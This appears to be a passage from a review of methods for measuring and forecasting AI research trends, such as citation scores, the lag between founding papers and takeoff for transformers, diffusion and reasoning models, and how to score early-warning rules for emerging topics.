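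The formula doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of citation, and small differences between windows can determine the ranking. If the average paper in both windows had 0.5 citations, the standard deviation would have been 1.6 for BERT and 1.3 for the shared task. The same error recurred in 2023, when Eger, Leiter and colleagues ranked the description of a SemEval competition 28th, with 36 citations and a score of 11.0. An analyst could remove most such cases by excluding papers whose titles name a shared task, or by ignoring citations from the competition's own proceedings.

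The evidence is better for the score as a general filter. Five years later, the 50 papers with the highest early scores in Newman's sample had 15 times as many citations as randomly chosen papers that had started with the same number of citations.

### The NLLG reports

The research group Natural Language Learning & Generation (NLLG) used the score in a series of reports on the most influential AI papers. The first, by Eger, Leiter and colleagues, ranked 20,843 papers from the first half of 2023, comparing each with papers first posted in the same calendar week. The researchers removed any top paper that had been available elsewhere before it reached arXiv.

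With fixed weeks, a paper posted late on Saturday is compared with different papers than one posted early on Sunday. In the fourth report, covering January 2023 to September 2024, Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) calculated each paper's score for all seven possible starting days. They then subtracted the standard deviation of the seven scores from their average, which lowers the rank of papers whose score depends heavily on which day the week starts.

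The score also has a ceiling of about √n, where n is the number of papers compared, because a very highly cited paper increases the standard deviation too. The first report covered about 800 papers a week, so the ceiling was about 28. LLaMA, a language model from Meta, scored 28.1 with 874 citations, while Google's PaLM 2 scored 25.2 with only 82. The fourth report covered about 1,400 papers a week, so the ceiling was about 37 in an average week, and the highest score was 38.4. Top scores will therefore tend to rise as arXiv grows, even if no paper has more influence than before.

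Citation data also contain errors. Semantic Scholar, the database that NLLG used, listed 874 citations for LLaMA when Google Scholar listed 710. By the fourth report, a fault in Semantic Scholar had credited one paper with over 900 citations, most of which belonged to other articles in the same journal. The paper would have ranked first if the researchers had not checked.

Leiter and colleagues conclude that language research is losing its dominance among the top 40 papers, since it accounted for 24 of them in the first report and 17 in the fourth. But the first report covered only papers listed under cs.CL or cs.LG, whereas the fourth also included computer vision (cs.CV) and artificial intelligence (cs.AI). Some of the decline must come from the wider search, and with a list this short, one paper changes the share by 2.5 percentage points.

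The list also changes as citations come in. Eighteen of the 40 papers in the fourth report were not in the previous report's list eight months earlier, although seven of them were already on arXiv at that time. One of those seven was a December 2023 survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. It rose from outside the top 40 to tenth place, so an analyst who scored each paper only once, soon after posting, would have missed it.

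## Timing the rise of transformers, diffusion models and reasoning models

Once a topic has a series, an analyst can check how quickly past shifts in AI research showed up in it. Transformers, diffusion models and reasoning models are good tests because each changed the field and has a starting date that is easy to find. It is much harder to determine when papers on each began to appear in large numbers.

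### Two starting clocks

The registration lag is the time from the start of a shift to its takeoff in the paper record. Takeoff is the first period in which the topic's share passes a stated level and keeps rising. The start can be the founding paper, which first described the technique in the form that others took up. It can also be the first striking public demonstration, when people outside the original team could see what the technique does. If F, D and T are the dates of the founding paper, the demonstration and the takeoff, then:

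lag from the paper = T − F

lag from the demonstration = T − D

If the second lag is negative, the number of papers began rising sharply before the demonstration, and someone tracking it could have had some warning. If the lag is positive and short, the rise is mostly a reaction to the demonstration.

The founding, demonstration and takeoff dates for these topics all depend on judgment. Diffusion models have two possible founding papers, published five years apart. One demonstration impressed language researchers in 2018 but went largely unnoticed by the public. The takeoff year can differ depending on whether the threshold is 1% or 5% of papers.

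### Yearly counts from five conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban provide the most useful yearly counts, drawn from five leading AI conferences. The shares below are their counts divided by the total number of papers each year, which was 8,733 in 2022, 12,121 in 2023, 14,399 in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025.

| Topic | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | 128 (1.5%) | 757 (6.2%) | 1,696 (11.8%) | 2,101 (10.6%) |
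| Any phrase with "language model" | under 340 (under 3.9%) | 944 (7.8%) | not stated | 3,720 (18.8%) |
| The label "reasoning" | not stated | none | 47 (0.3%) | 216 (1.1%) |

Diffusion models were almost absent before 2021. The language model count was under 340 in every year through 2022 according to the main text, but a chart caption applies that limit only to the years before 2022, so the 2022 figure is a little uncertain.

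In 2025 the number of diffusion papers rose by 24% while the total rose by 38%, so the topic's share fell. The 2025 total may be too high because the figure for the language conference ACL is unusually large. But if we leave ACL out and assume it had no diffusion papers, the share still falls, from 14.6% to 13.8%. A change of name doesn't explain the fall either. Papers on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, rose from 30 to 118, but if we count them all as diffusion papers, the share still falls, from 12.0% in 2024 to 11.2% in 2025. Du and colleagues also found a rising count and a falling share in their feed of popular preprints.

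### Why conference counts trail preprints

Authors submit a conference paper five to seven months before the conference takes place. These were the approximate dates for 2025:

| Conference | Submission deadline | Conference | Share of the year's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | Start of October 2024 | April 2025 | 19% |
| CVPR (computer vision) | Mid-November 2024 | June 2025 | 14% |
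| ICML (machine learning) | End of January 2025 | July 2025 | 17% |
| ACL (language) | Mid-February 2025 | July 2025 | 23% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | Mid-May 2025 | December 2025 | 27% |

Many authors post a paper on arXiv around the time they submit it to a conference, so arXiv counts can show a shift in topics months before conference proceedings do. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, makes this delay visible because it applies the same list of 90 keywords to arXiv papers in four AI categories and to papers at several conferences. The shares below come from its counts.

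| Share of papers with a language-model keyword | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 10.9% | 20.2% | 32.3% |
| ICLR | 13.1% | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| ACL | 28.5% | 41.5% | 77.4% |
| EMNLP (language) | 37.9% | 55.9% | 81.1% |

On arXiv, the share grew by 86% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. At ICLR, it grew by only 22% in 2023 and then by 87% in 2024, probably because papers for ICLR 2023 were due in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. ACL shows the same delay, with growth of 46% and then 86%.

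The levels are less comparable than the growth rates, partly because the arXiv papers include computer vision. Fewer than 20% of papers in that field mentioned language models even in early 2025, compared with around 80% in arXiv's language category. The keywords also produced false matches. When the researchers had an AI model check the matches, it classified about a fifth of those from arXiv as not mentioning language models.

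A yearly count can't show when within the year a shift happened. ACL and EMNLP serve the same research community, but in 2023 the share of language-model papers was 14 percentage points higher at EMNLP in December than at ACL in July. The figure for 2023 includes both conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban report that major topics surged one to three years after they first appeared at scale. In yearly data, a one-year gap could mean four months, if the topic appeared in December and surged the following April, or 20 months, if it appeared in April and surged in December of the following year.

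Monthly arXiv counts are much better for dating, but they are cyclical. Leiter and colleagues found that computer vision's share of AI preprints tends to be high in months when the shares of language and machine learning are low, and they suspect that conference schedules are the cause. A topic concentrated in vision, such as diffusion, can therefore cross 1% of all AI papers for a month just because a vision deadline has passed. Calculating the share within one category, and requiring it to stay above the threshold for several months, guards against this.

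### Transformers

A transformer is a neural network that processes all the words in a passage at once and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give every other word. Earlier language networks processed text one word at a time, which made them slow to train on large amounts of text.

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer in June 2017 as a system for translation. In October 2018 Google researchers presented BERT, a transformer they had trained to fill in missing words and could then adapt to many other tasks. It set records on eleven language tests, which makes it the natural choice for the first demonstration. *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (2023) also dates the shift in language research to 2018. Google researchers applied a nearly unmodified transformer to images in October 2020, and ChatGPT brought transformers to the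 general public in November 2022.

Machine translation, the subject of the paper that introduced transformers, would have been a poor topic for tracking their rise. Khanbayov and Kurban found that neural machine translation peaked at 64 ACL papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. The word "transformer" is not much better. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) sorted 16,979 language-model papers posted to arXiv between January 2018 and early September 2023 into 40 topics. Papers on transformers and similar architectures fell from 2.8% of the total in 2018–2022 to 1.0% in 2023, and papers on BERT and embeddings fell from 7.7% to 2.2%. By then almost every paper in the collection depended on transformers, so few authors needed to make the design their subject.

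Neither study gives a year-by-year count of transformer papers, so the date of their takeoff can only be narrowed to a range. Transformers had clearly taken off by February 2021, when submissions closed for that year's ACL. The metadata study *D3* counted 90 papers at that conference with "bert" in their abstracts, or 4.9% of the 1,849 papers that Khanbayov and Kurban list for it.

The takeoff was probably earlier. Movva and colleagues found that 29% of papers in arXiv's language category (cs.CL) from 2018 to 2022 contained a keyword such as "language model" or the name of a model like BERT. *LLLMs* reports shares of 28.5% for ACL and 37.9% for EMNLP in 2022. If the share in cs.CL was about a third in 2021 and 2022, and those two years supplied about half of the papers, the share for 2018–2020 must have averaged about 25%. This is only a rough check, because the two keyword lists differ and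 researchers used the term "language model" long before transformers. But it fits a takeoff in 2019 or 2020, as does BERT's second place in Eger, Li and colleagues' citation ranking of language papers at the end of 2018.

Transformers took longer to reach computer vision. Khanbayov and Kurban found no papers on large language models at CVPR before 2020. Papers there on vision-language models rose from almost none in 2020 to about 70 in 2025, or 2.4% of the conference's papers. These counts leave out part of the spread, because transformers also moved into image generation, in papers that are counted as diffusion research. Du and colleagues found that within diffusion research, transformer-based designs gained ground while mentions of older designs faded.

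Whether papers led or followed depends on the audience. Language researchers took up transformers after BERT, but years before ChatGPT. Most other fields moved after ChatGPT, as these figures from Movva and colleagues show:

| arXiv category | Language-model papers, 2018–2022 | Language-model papers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and Language | 29% | 55% |
| Computers and Society | 0.8% | 16% |

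Language-model papers reached 12% of all computer science and statistics papers from the second quarter of 2023. The study's totals imply an average of about 3% in 2018–2022. Newcomers wrote much of the additional work. In 2023, 49.5% of first authors on language-model papers had never co-authored a paper listed under cs.CL, up from 41% in 2022. More than half of these newcomers had already published in another field, most often computer vision or machine learning. ChatGPT therefore drew established researchers away from other work, as well as attracting students writing their first papers.

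Software engineering was one of the fields that followed, and language models appeared in 19% of its papers in 2023. The share later rose quickly. The blog Shape of Code calculated that it would reach 100% in about 18 months if it kept rising at the same rate, but the blogger expects growth to slow before then.

### Diffusion models

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to images in many small steps and train a neural network to undo each step. To make a new image, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a written description.

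| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues describe the method |
| June 2020 | Ho, Jain and Abbeel publish *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, which makes it produce high-quality images |
| May 2021 | OpenAI researchers report beating the best earlier image generators on standard tests |
| April 2022 | OpenAI shows DALL·E 2, which makes images from text |
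| August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run |

"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" (2020) is a better starting point for the rise of diffusion models than "Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics" (2015), which introduced the method. Few researchers worked on the method in the five years between the two papers, and most later papers build on the 2020 version. DALL·E 2 was the first demonstration to impress a wide public, though Stable Diffusion may have mattered more to researchers because they could modify it.

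If the threshold for takeoff is a 1% share of papers, diffusion models took off at the 2022 conferences. Their submission deadlines ran from October 2021 to May 2022, so researchers submitted all 128 diffusion papers before Stable Diffusion existed. Only NeurIPS, with 31% of that year's papers, had a deadline after the launch of DALL·E 2, and that left researchers about six weeks to react. The rise to 1.5% therefore came almost entirely from researchers who were already convinced, perhaps by the results of May 2021.

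The much larger rise to 757 papers in 2023 came after the demonstrations. Authors submitted those papers between September 2022 and May 2023, when the image generators were famous and the code for one of them was free. Some of the growth would have happened anyway because the topic was already expanding quickly, and the yearly counts can't separate that growth from the effect of the image generators.

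Two surveys also fit this order of events. *Diffusion Models in NLP* (2023), which covers diffusion in language research, dates its first three papers to 2021 and another 19 to 2022, so the method was spreading to a second field within about a year of the 2020 paper. *Diffusion-Based Visual Art Creation* (2024) found that most of the papers it surveyed appeared after June 2022, and that work on applications surged in 2023. Both surveys cover small, hand-picked sets of papers, so they are better evidence of the order of events than of the volume of research.

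Developers' interest shifted faster than conference papers did. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) studied about 75,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and reports that attention shifted to Stable Diffusion and its variants in the third quarter of 2022. Stable Diffusion was available for less than six weeks of that quarter. ICLR, held in May 2023, was the first of the five conferences that could include papers responding to it.

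Movva and colleagues found that the phrase "stable diffusion" was 44 times as common in abstracts in 2023 as in 2018–2022, while "diffusion models" was 12 times as common. The first ratio is inflated because the name existed for only about the last four of those 60 months. Any name coined late in the comparison period will appear to surge afterwards, even if its use hardly changes after the first month.

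### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which gets an ordinary language model to do this by including worked examples in the prompt. Developers train newer reasoning models to produce long chains of steps on their own, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

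OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first striking demonstration of a reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), it introduced test-time scaling, in which a model's results improve when it generates longer reasoning before answering. OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download, with a paper on its training.

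Papers on chain-of-thought reasoning were multiplying more than a year before o1. Movva and colleagues found that the topic "Reasoning & Chain-of-Thought" rose from 1.9% of language-model papers in 2018–2022 to 6.6% in 2023, or from about 200 papers in five years to about 425 in just over eight months. Little of this research could have concerned models trained the way R1 was.

The conference counts seem to show a later takeoff, but they miss many papers about reasoning. Khanbayov and Kurban's label "reasoning" first appears in 2024, with 47 papers, and reaches 1.1% in 2025. In *LLLMs*, two clustering methods classed 26% and 36% of 2,387 conference papers on the limitations of language models as about reasoning, or roughly 630 to 870 papers from 2022 to 2024. Many of these came from conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's collection. The 2025 rise may be partly due to more authors using the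 word "reasoning" in their titles and keywords. Many of the papers in *LLLMs* were also about how badly models reasoned, so even a good count of the word would mix studies of that weakness with attempts to fix it.

Papers at the 2025 conferences could build on o1, but most were due too early to build much on R1. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, after the deadlines for ICLR and CVPR, ten days before ICML's and less than four weeks before ACL's. Only NeurIPS, with 27% of the year's papers, gave authors several months to respond. Most conference papers that build on R1 would therefore have appeared in 2026, after the dataset ends.

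Papers responding to DeepSeek-R1 appeared on arXiv within weeks. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), posted in April, cites an open project to reproduce R1 that began in January, a February paper on attacks that make reasoning models waste computation, and a March survey of ways to shorten their reasoning. By May there were enough attempts to replicate R1 for a survey devoted to them, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

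The same reference list shows that this line of work began before R1. Two entries, one on training models to reason with reinforcement learning and one on shortening o1-like reasoning, have slightly lower arXiv identifiers than R1's own paper, so they can hardly have been responses to it. But R1 probably made the work much easier to join, because it came with a published method, GRPO. By early 2025, most of the reinforcement learning papers in Du and colleagues' feed mentioned GRPO.

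Reference lists show how soon the first papers appeared, but they don't show how many followed. Du and colleagues chart topic shares every two months, and reinforcement learning rises to the top in mid-2025. However, they smooth the lines with a bell-shaped average. If its stated width of 0.8 refers to two-month steps, a sudden jump in the data would look like a climb lasting about four months and starting before the jump. The chart can therefore place the surge in mid-2025 but can't tie it to a particular month or release.

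### The lags on both clocks

The table dates each conference takeoff by when the papers were submitted, since this is closer to when preprints appeared. The ranges run from the first deadline to the last, except those for transformers, which run from BERT's release to the ACL deadline of February 2021.

| Shift and level | Founding paper | Demonstration | Takeoff | Lag from paper | Lag from demonstration |
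|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, in language research | June 2017 | BERT, October 2018 | October 2018 to February 2021 | 16 to 44 months | 0 to 28 months |
| Language models at five conferences, 5% | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | September 2022 to May 2023 | 63 to 71 months | −2 to 6 months |
| Diffusion, 1% | June 2020 | DALL·E 2, April 2022 | October 2021 to May 2022 | 16 to 23 months | −6 to 1 months |
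| Diffusion, 5% | June 2020 | DALL·E 2, April 2022 | September 2022 to May 2023 | 27 to 35 months | 5 to 13 months |
| The label "reasoning", 1% | January 2022 | o1, September 2024 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 33 to 40 months | 1 to 8 months |

The takeoff for reasoning models is provisional because the data end in 2025 and the share may not have kept rising. For diffusion, the lag between paper and takeoff would be more than five years longer if measured from the 2015 paper instead. For reasoning models, measuring from the R1 paper would shorten the lag to at most four months.

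Diffusion is the best case for preprints as an early signal, but the result depends on the threshold. Diffusion papers reached 1% before DALL·E 2 and 5% only after it. A monitor with a low threshold could have flagged diffusion early, but it would also have flagged many topics that never became important. For reasoning models, the early signal was in papers on chain-of-thought prompting, and an analyst would have had to guess that prompting would lead to a new way of training models. Transformers give the least support for early warning because there is no evidence here of a surge before BERT, though the growth after BERT gave years of notice before ChatGPT.

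Monthly arXiv data could settle whether researchers turned to diffusion models before the public did. An analyst could count papers in the computer vision category (cs.CV) whose abstracts contain "diffusion model", by the date of their first version, from January 2020 to December 2022. If their share of cs.CV papers passed 1% before April 2022 and stayed above it, researchers moved first. Restricting the search to cs.CV helps exclude papers from other fields, where "diffusion model" can also mean a model of how rumours or diseases spread.

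## Flagging rising topics early and scoring the flags

Diffusion models passed 1% of papers at the leading AI conferences in 2022, a year before their main surge. An analyst who flagged them then would have been right, but one correct flag is weak evidence that a method works unless we also know how many other topics it flagged and how many of those failed to grow.

A fair score takes four steps, and the analyst should finish the first two before looking at any outcomes:

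- Write down the rule that turns a topic's series into a flag, including every threshold.
- Define success, for example as a tripling of yearly papers within three years.
- Apply the rule to data up to a cut-off year, and judge the flags only on later years.
- Compare the result with the base rate, which is the share of all topics that succeeded.

Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, adds that the base rate should come from the topics the method was choosing among. Gracia tested a detector that narrows biomedical topics to promising candidates and then picks 20 of them a year. Of its 120 picks over six years, 85 succeeded, meaning that the topic's yearly papers tripled within three years and reached at least 100. Random picks from the same candidates would have had 26.7 successes, so the detector had 3.2 times as many. Random picks from all topics would have had 1.8,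 and using that base rate would have raised the ratio to 47.

Nobody outside Gracia's company can check the detector, because the company keeps its design secret. The results for some well-known methods on the same data are more useful:

| Method | Picks that tripled, out of 120 | Picks that fell by 30% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most papers in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
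| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Kleinberg's burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Picking the fastest-growing topics found 22 successes but more than twice as many collapses. Reporting only the successes would have hidden the method's main weakness.

Information from later years can also leak into a test. Gracia found that a revised version of the detector had used data up to 2025, including the decline in COVID-19 literature, to judge candidates from 2021. The revised version did far worse without the later data.

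### An early-warning rule for AI conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban propose a rule for AI topics and test it on their collection of papers from five conferences. It flags a topic that meets all four of these conditions:

- **Recent appearance:** the topic first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- **Fast growth:** its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
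- **Spread:** it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- **Size:** it had between 5 and 300 papers in the year.

The test applied the rule to data up to 2022 and covered the 223 topics with at least ten papers that year. A topic counted as a success, or "explosion", if its best year in 2023–2025 had at least three times as many papers as 2022.

| | Surged in 2023–2025 | Did not surge | Total |
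|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Three figures follow from the table:

- Precision, the share of flagged topics that surged, is 19 / 71 = 27%.
- Recall, the share of surging topics that the rule flagged, is 19 / 30 = 63%.
- The base rate is 30 / 223 = 13.5%.

Flagged topics surged twice as often as topics overall, 27% compared with 13.5%. The rule found 19 surges with its 71 flags, while flagging 71 topics at random would have found about ten. If the topics were independent, luck alone would produce 19 less than once in a thousand tries. They are not fully independent, since related topics rise together, but the rule very probably picked up a real signal. With only 71 flags, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 38%.

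Overall accuracy would be a poor way to score the rule. It was right about 160 of the 223 topics (72%), while an analyst who never flagged anything would have been right about 193 (87%) despite missing every surge.

Most of the false alarms were topics that grew quickly until 2022 and then levelled off. Causal inference and federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays on many separate devices, both peaked at 2.5 times their 2022 counts. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones, reached 2.1 times. The misses include interpretability, the study of how models work inside, which grew 4.4-fold, and generative models, which grew 4.8-fold. Both had appeared before 2020, so they failed the rule's requirement that a topic be new.

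### How demanding the test was

The definition of success uses the number of papers, and the conferences themselves were growing fast. They published 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that merely kept its share would have ended up with 2.27 times as many papers. The rise in share that a tripled count requires depends on the year in which the topic peaked:

| Year of the topic's peak | All papers, relative to 2022 | Rise in share needed to triple the count |
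|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.39 | 2.2-fold |
| 2024 | 1.65 | 1.8-fold |
| 2025 | 2.27 | 1.3-fold |

Leaving out the language conference ACL, whose 2025 total looks too high, raises the last figure only to 1.4. By 2025, a topic could therefore "explode" by increasing its share by about a third. The gap between a hit and a false alarm was also small. If federated learning peaked in 2025, its share rose by 10%, which made it a false alarm, but a rise of 32% would have made it a hit.

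Even so, only 30 of the 223 topics passed. Most established topics lost share as language models and diffusion models took up more of the conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban have published their labels, counts and code, so an analyst looking for changes of direction could rerun the test with success defined as a doubling of share.

The test also left out the newest topics, so the recall of 63% applies only to topics with at least ten papers in 2022. A topic with fewer counted as neither a hit nor a miss, however large it later became. The label "reasoning" had no papers until 2024, so no rule could have found it in the 2022 data. The label "large language models" had five papers at ACL in 2022. Unless the other four conferences added at least five more, the test excluded the largest surge in the collection.

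Khanbayov and Kurban had some knowledge of the outcomes when they designed the rule. It was inspired by five earlier cases: transformers, diffusion models, large language models, neural radiance fields and 3D Gaussian splatting. The last two are ways to build three-dimensional scenes from images. All except transformers peaked or surged after 2022, inside the test period. The researchers write that they set the thresholds using only data from 2017–2021, but they also acknowledge tuning the criteria on these cases.

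The direct effect on the score is probably small. Gaussian splatting was too new to be in the test, which leaves three cases. Suppose each supplied two hits, because the researchers' labels often treat singular and plural as separate topics. Without those six hits, precision would be 13 / 65 = 20%, still nearly double the base rate of 24 / 217 = 11%. Anyone who had watched diffusion models take off would also naturally choose conditions that diffusion models met, and that problem is harder to measure. This study appeared in June 2026, when the outcomes for 2023–2025 were already known, so only its forecasts for later years are true predictions, although Gracia calls it the closest case found to a sealed prediction that someone later judged.

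Gracia's point about candidates also applies here. The 13.5% base rate includes old and very large topics, which seldom triple. If young, small topics surge more often anyway, part of the rule's advantage comes from the conditions on age and size, and the condition on growth adds less than it seems to. Scoring each of the four conditions separately would show whether this is the case.

### The topics flagged in 2025

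Applied to the 2025 papers, the rule flags 126 topics. Khanbayov and Kurban single out the ones growing fastest, including these:

| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Papers needed in one year to triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 | 300 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| Multimodal language models | 12 | 67 | 201 |
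| Agents | 12 | 51 | 153 |
| State space models | 11 | 42 | 126 |
| World models | 10 | 40 | 120 |

World models are learned simulations that let a system predict what its actions will do. State space models are an alternative to the transformer, and they need less additional computation as the text gets longer.

If precision stays at 27%, about 34 of the 126 topics will surge by 2028, with a range of 23 to 48 given the uncertainty in the 2022 test. Topics at the top of the list may do better than average, but the researchers don't report precision for them separately.

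Precision would fall if surges became rarer. Suppose the conferences grow more slowly and the share of topics that surge drops to 7%. If the rule still catches 63% of surges and wrongly flags 27% of other topics, its precision will be about 15%, or 19 surges among the 126 flagged topics.

Some flags also overlap. "Agent", "agents", "LLM agents" and "multi-agent system" are four separate labels, so one boom in agent research could count as four hits, and one disappointment as four false alarms. Merging such labels before the outcome is known would prevent this.

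Khanbayov and Kurban expect reasoning papers to grow to perhaps 500 or more a year in 2026–2027. Five hundred would be 2.3 times the 2025 count, so reasoning, which they call their strongest signal, could meet that forecast and still not meet their own definition of an explosion. It would therefore help to decide now which standard to use when scoring the list in 2028.

### A higher standard for early warning

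Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, describe a standard from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. After consulting analysts who might use such forecasts, an IARPA programme settled on 33% precision and 50% recall as the least that would be useful. The two combine into a critical success index, a measure that weather forecasters use:

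critical success index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

The standard works out to 25%. The rule for AI conferences scores just below that, at 19 / 82 = 23%. Its recall is higher than IARPA asked for, but its precision is lower.

Klavans and colleagues did better in computing. They grouped tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 small research communities based on which papers cite each other, then forecast which communities would grow exceptionally over three years. They measured growth by share of the literature, so a community could not qualify just because the whole literature grew. Its share had to rise at least 8% a year from its previous peak, which compounds to 26% over three years, close to the 1.3-fold rise in the AI test. Of the 3,261 computing communities they assessed in 2014, 172 (5%) met this threshold. The forecast had 43% precision and 65% recall, so a flagged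 community was about eight times as likely to meet the threshold as the average community.

The comparison isn't exact, because the topics, years and definitions differ. The team also fitted its formula partly on the 2014 forecasts, though a formula with four weights and about 160,000 cases is unlikely to overfit much.

An arXiv monitor could easily track how long ago each topic's share of papers peaked. Among communities with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18% of those whose share was at a record high went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 7% of those that had peaked a year earlier and 1.6% of those that had peaked two years earlier. A topic whose share has been below its record for several years is rarely worth flagging, even if its paper count is still rising.

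In 2020 the team published a list of ten AI topics that, based on its data up to 2018, seemed likely to grow exceptionally by 2021. Generative adversarial networks came first, followed by topics such as fault diagnosis, image captioning, few-shot learning and word embeddings. The team planned to score the list once the 2021 data were available. Gracia looked for a published score but found none.

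### How a forecast from 2019 turned out

Eger and colleagues used a simpler forecasting method at about the same time. They predicted that the topics most common among their top-scoring arXiv papers would remain the most prominent. These were text generation in language research, and reinforcement learning and adversarial methods in machine learning.

**Text generation** was a good prediction, because systems that generate text came to dominate language research and then much of AI. But the researchers used the term broadly, to include machine translation, dialogue, summarisation and question answering, and not all of these did well. For example, machine translation peaked at ACL in the year of the forecast.

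**Reinforcement learning** remained a leading method, with more papers than any other topic at two of the three machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, over 2017 to 2025 as a whole. But its share of all papers at the five conferences barely rose, so the forecast was right about its rank but did not identify a surge. Only 5% of the top language papers in 2018 used the method, and Eger and colleagues left open whether it suited language at all, but reasoning models have since shown that it does.

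**Adversarial methods** lost their lead. The label covered attacks that fool neural networks and ways of training networks to resist those attacks. Khanbayov and Kurban's top 20, which combines volume with growth, includes no adversarial topic, although the related topic of robustness is seventh. Generative adversarial networks, which make images by setting two networks against each other, had a separate label and were also prominent in 2018. Diffusion models later replaced them as the leading way to generate images.

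One of the three predictions clearly came true, one came true in a weak sense and one mostly failed. This scoring is generous because the forecast had no date, threshold or base rate, only the claim that these topics would lead in the "short- and mid-term".

The most important development, the transformer, was already in Eger and colleagues' data. They recorded it as the method of BERT, their second-ranked language paper, but charted the language papers only by task and goal. They recorded BERT's task as "text representations", a topic they speculated would gradually decline. Papers about representations did become a smaller part of language research, but the transformer and BERT's way of training it spread to almost everything else. Charting the papers by method might have shown this.

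No ranking of papers from 2017 and 2018 could have flagged diffusion models, because hardly anyone was citing the idea yet. The paper that made them practical appeared in 2020.

### Predicting which ideas will meet

Entrants in the Science4Cast contest, held in late 2021, instead predicted which pairs of concepts AI researchers would soon study together. For the contest, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022, *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*) extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 arXiv papers and linked any two that appeared together in a title or abstract. The resulting network had almost 18 million dated links.

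Contestants received the network as of the end of 2017 and a million unlinked pairs of concepts. They had to rank the pairs by how likely each was to be linked by 2020. The concepts had no names in the data, so contestants could use only the pattern of links.

The score was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a method ranks a random pair that later linked above a random pair that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Across several versions of the task, Krenn and colleagues report AUCs of up to 0.93 for predicting a first link and more than 0.995 for predicting which pairs would appear together in at least three papers. The leading entry, described in *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (2022), combined decision trees with a neural network designed for this kind of network.

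Much of this success comes from the fact that popular concepts, such as "deep learning", eventually appear alongside almost every other concept. One method that used no learning and only added up the links each concept already had beat some of the neural networks.

A high AUC can also come with many false alarms when successes are rare. Only 1–3% of the pairs became linked. A ranking with an AUC of 0.93 might catch 80% of the pairs that later link while wrongly flagging 11% of the rest. In a million pairs, 2% of which later link, that would give 16,000 hits and about 108,000 false alarms, a precision of 13%.

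Links to new concepts were harder to predict. Andrades and Ñanculef (2022), in *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers*, report that the organisers' baseline scored 0.73 on practice data but 0.65 on pairs in which one concept had no links yet. Their own method scored 0.81 and 0.78. These scores may overstate how well the methods would forecast, because the organisers drew the list of concepts from papers up to 2020. A concept with no links in 2017 was on the list only because later papers used it, which a forecaster in 2017 could not have known.

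### From new links to important ones

Later work has tried to predict which new pairs will matter. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) added citations to a network of concepts from optics and quantum physics. Their model predicted which unlinked pairs would collect many citations within three years, with an AUC above 0.9 in most tests. But a pair can collect citations only after a paper links it. When the model had to separate pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, using only pairs that did become linked, its AUC on later years fell to about 0.67. Most of the original accuracy therefore came from predicting the link. The model's top suggestion for future research was to combine "renewable energy" with "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

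Researchers have since used language models for parts of the work. *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to extract concepts from abstracts, and reports better predictions when the system also has information about what the concepts mean. In *Bridging Concepts* (2026), Yoon, Hwang and colleagues use several language-model agents to assess each pair of concepts and design the final classifier. On papers from the data-mining conference CIKM, their system scored 0.75, where guessing scores about 0.5. That test used pairs from the same two years, 2024 and 2025, for both training and scoring. When the system was trained on earlier years and about half of the test concepts were new to it, the score fell to 0.64, which is the more relevant figure for forecasting.

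None of these systems predicts a surge. Two concepts count as linked once a single abstract mentions both, while a surge requires hundreds of researchers to choose the same subject. Khanbayov and Kurban found one paper labelled retrieval-augmented generation in 2023 and 97 in 2025. Even a perfect forecast of the first link between retrieval and text generation would not have predicted that growth. Krenn and colleagues suggest predicting the fastest-growing links instead, which would come closer to an early warning. That approach would still work only for concepts that already have names, and they list predicting new concepts as an unsolved problem.

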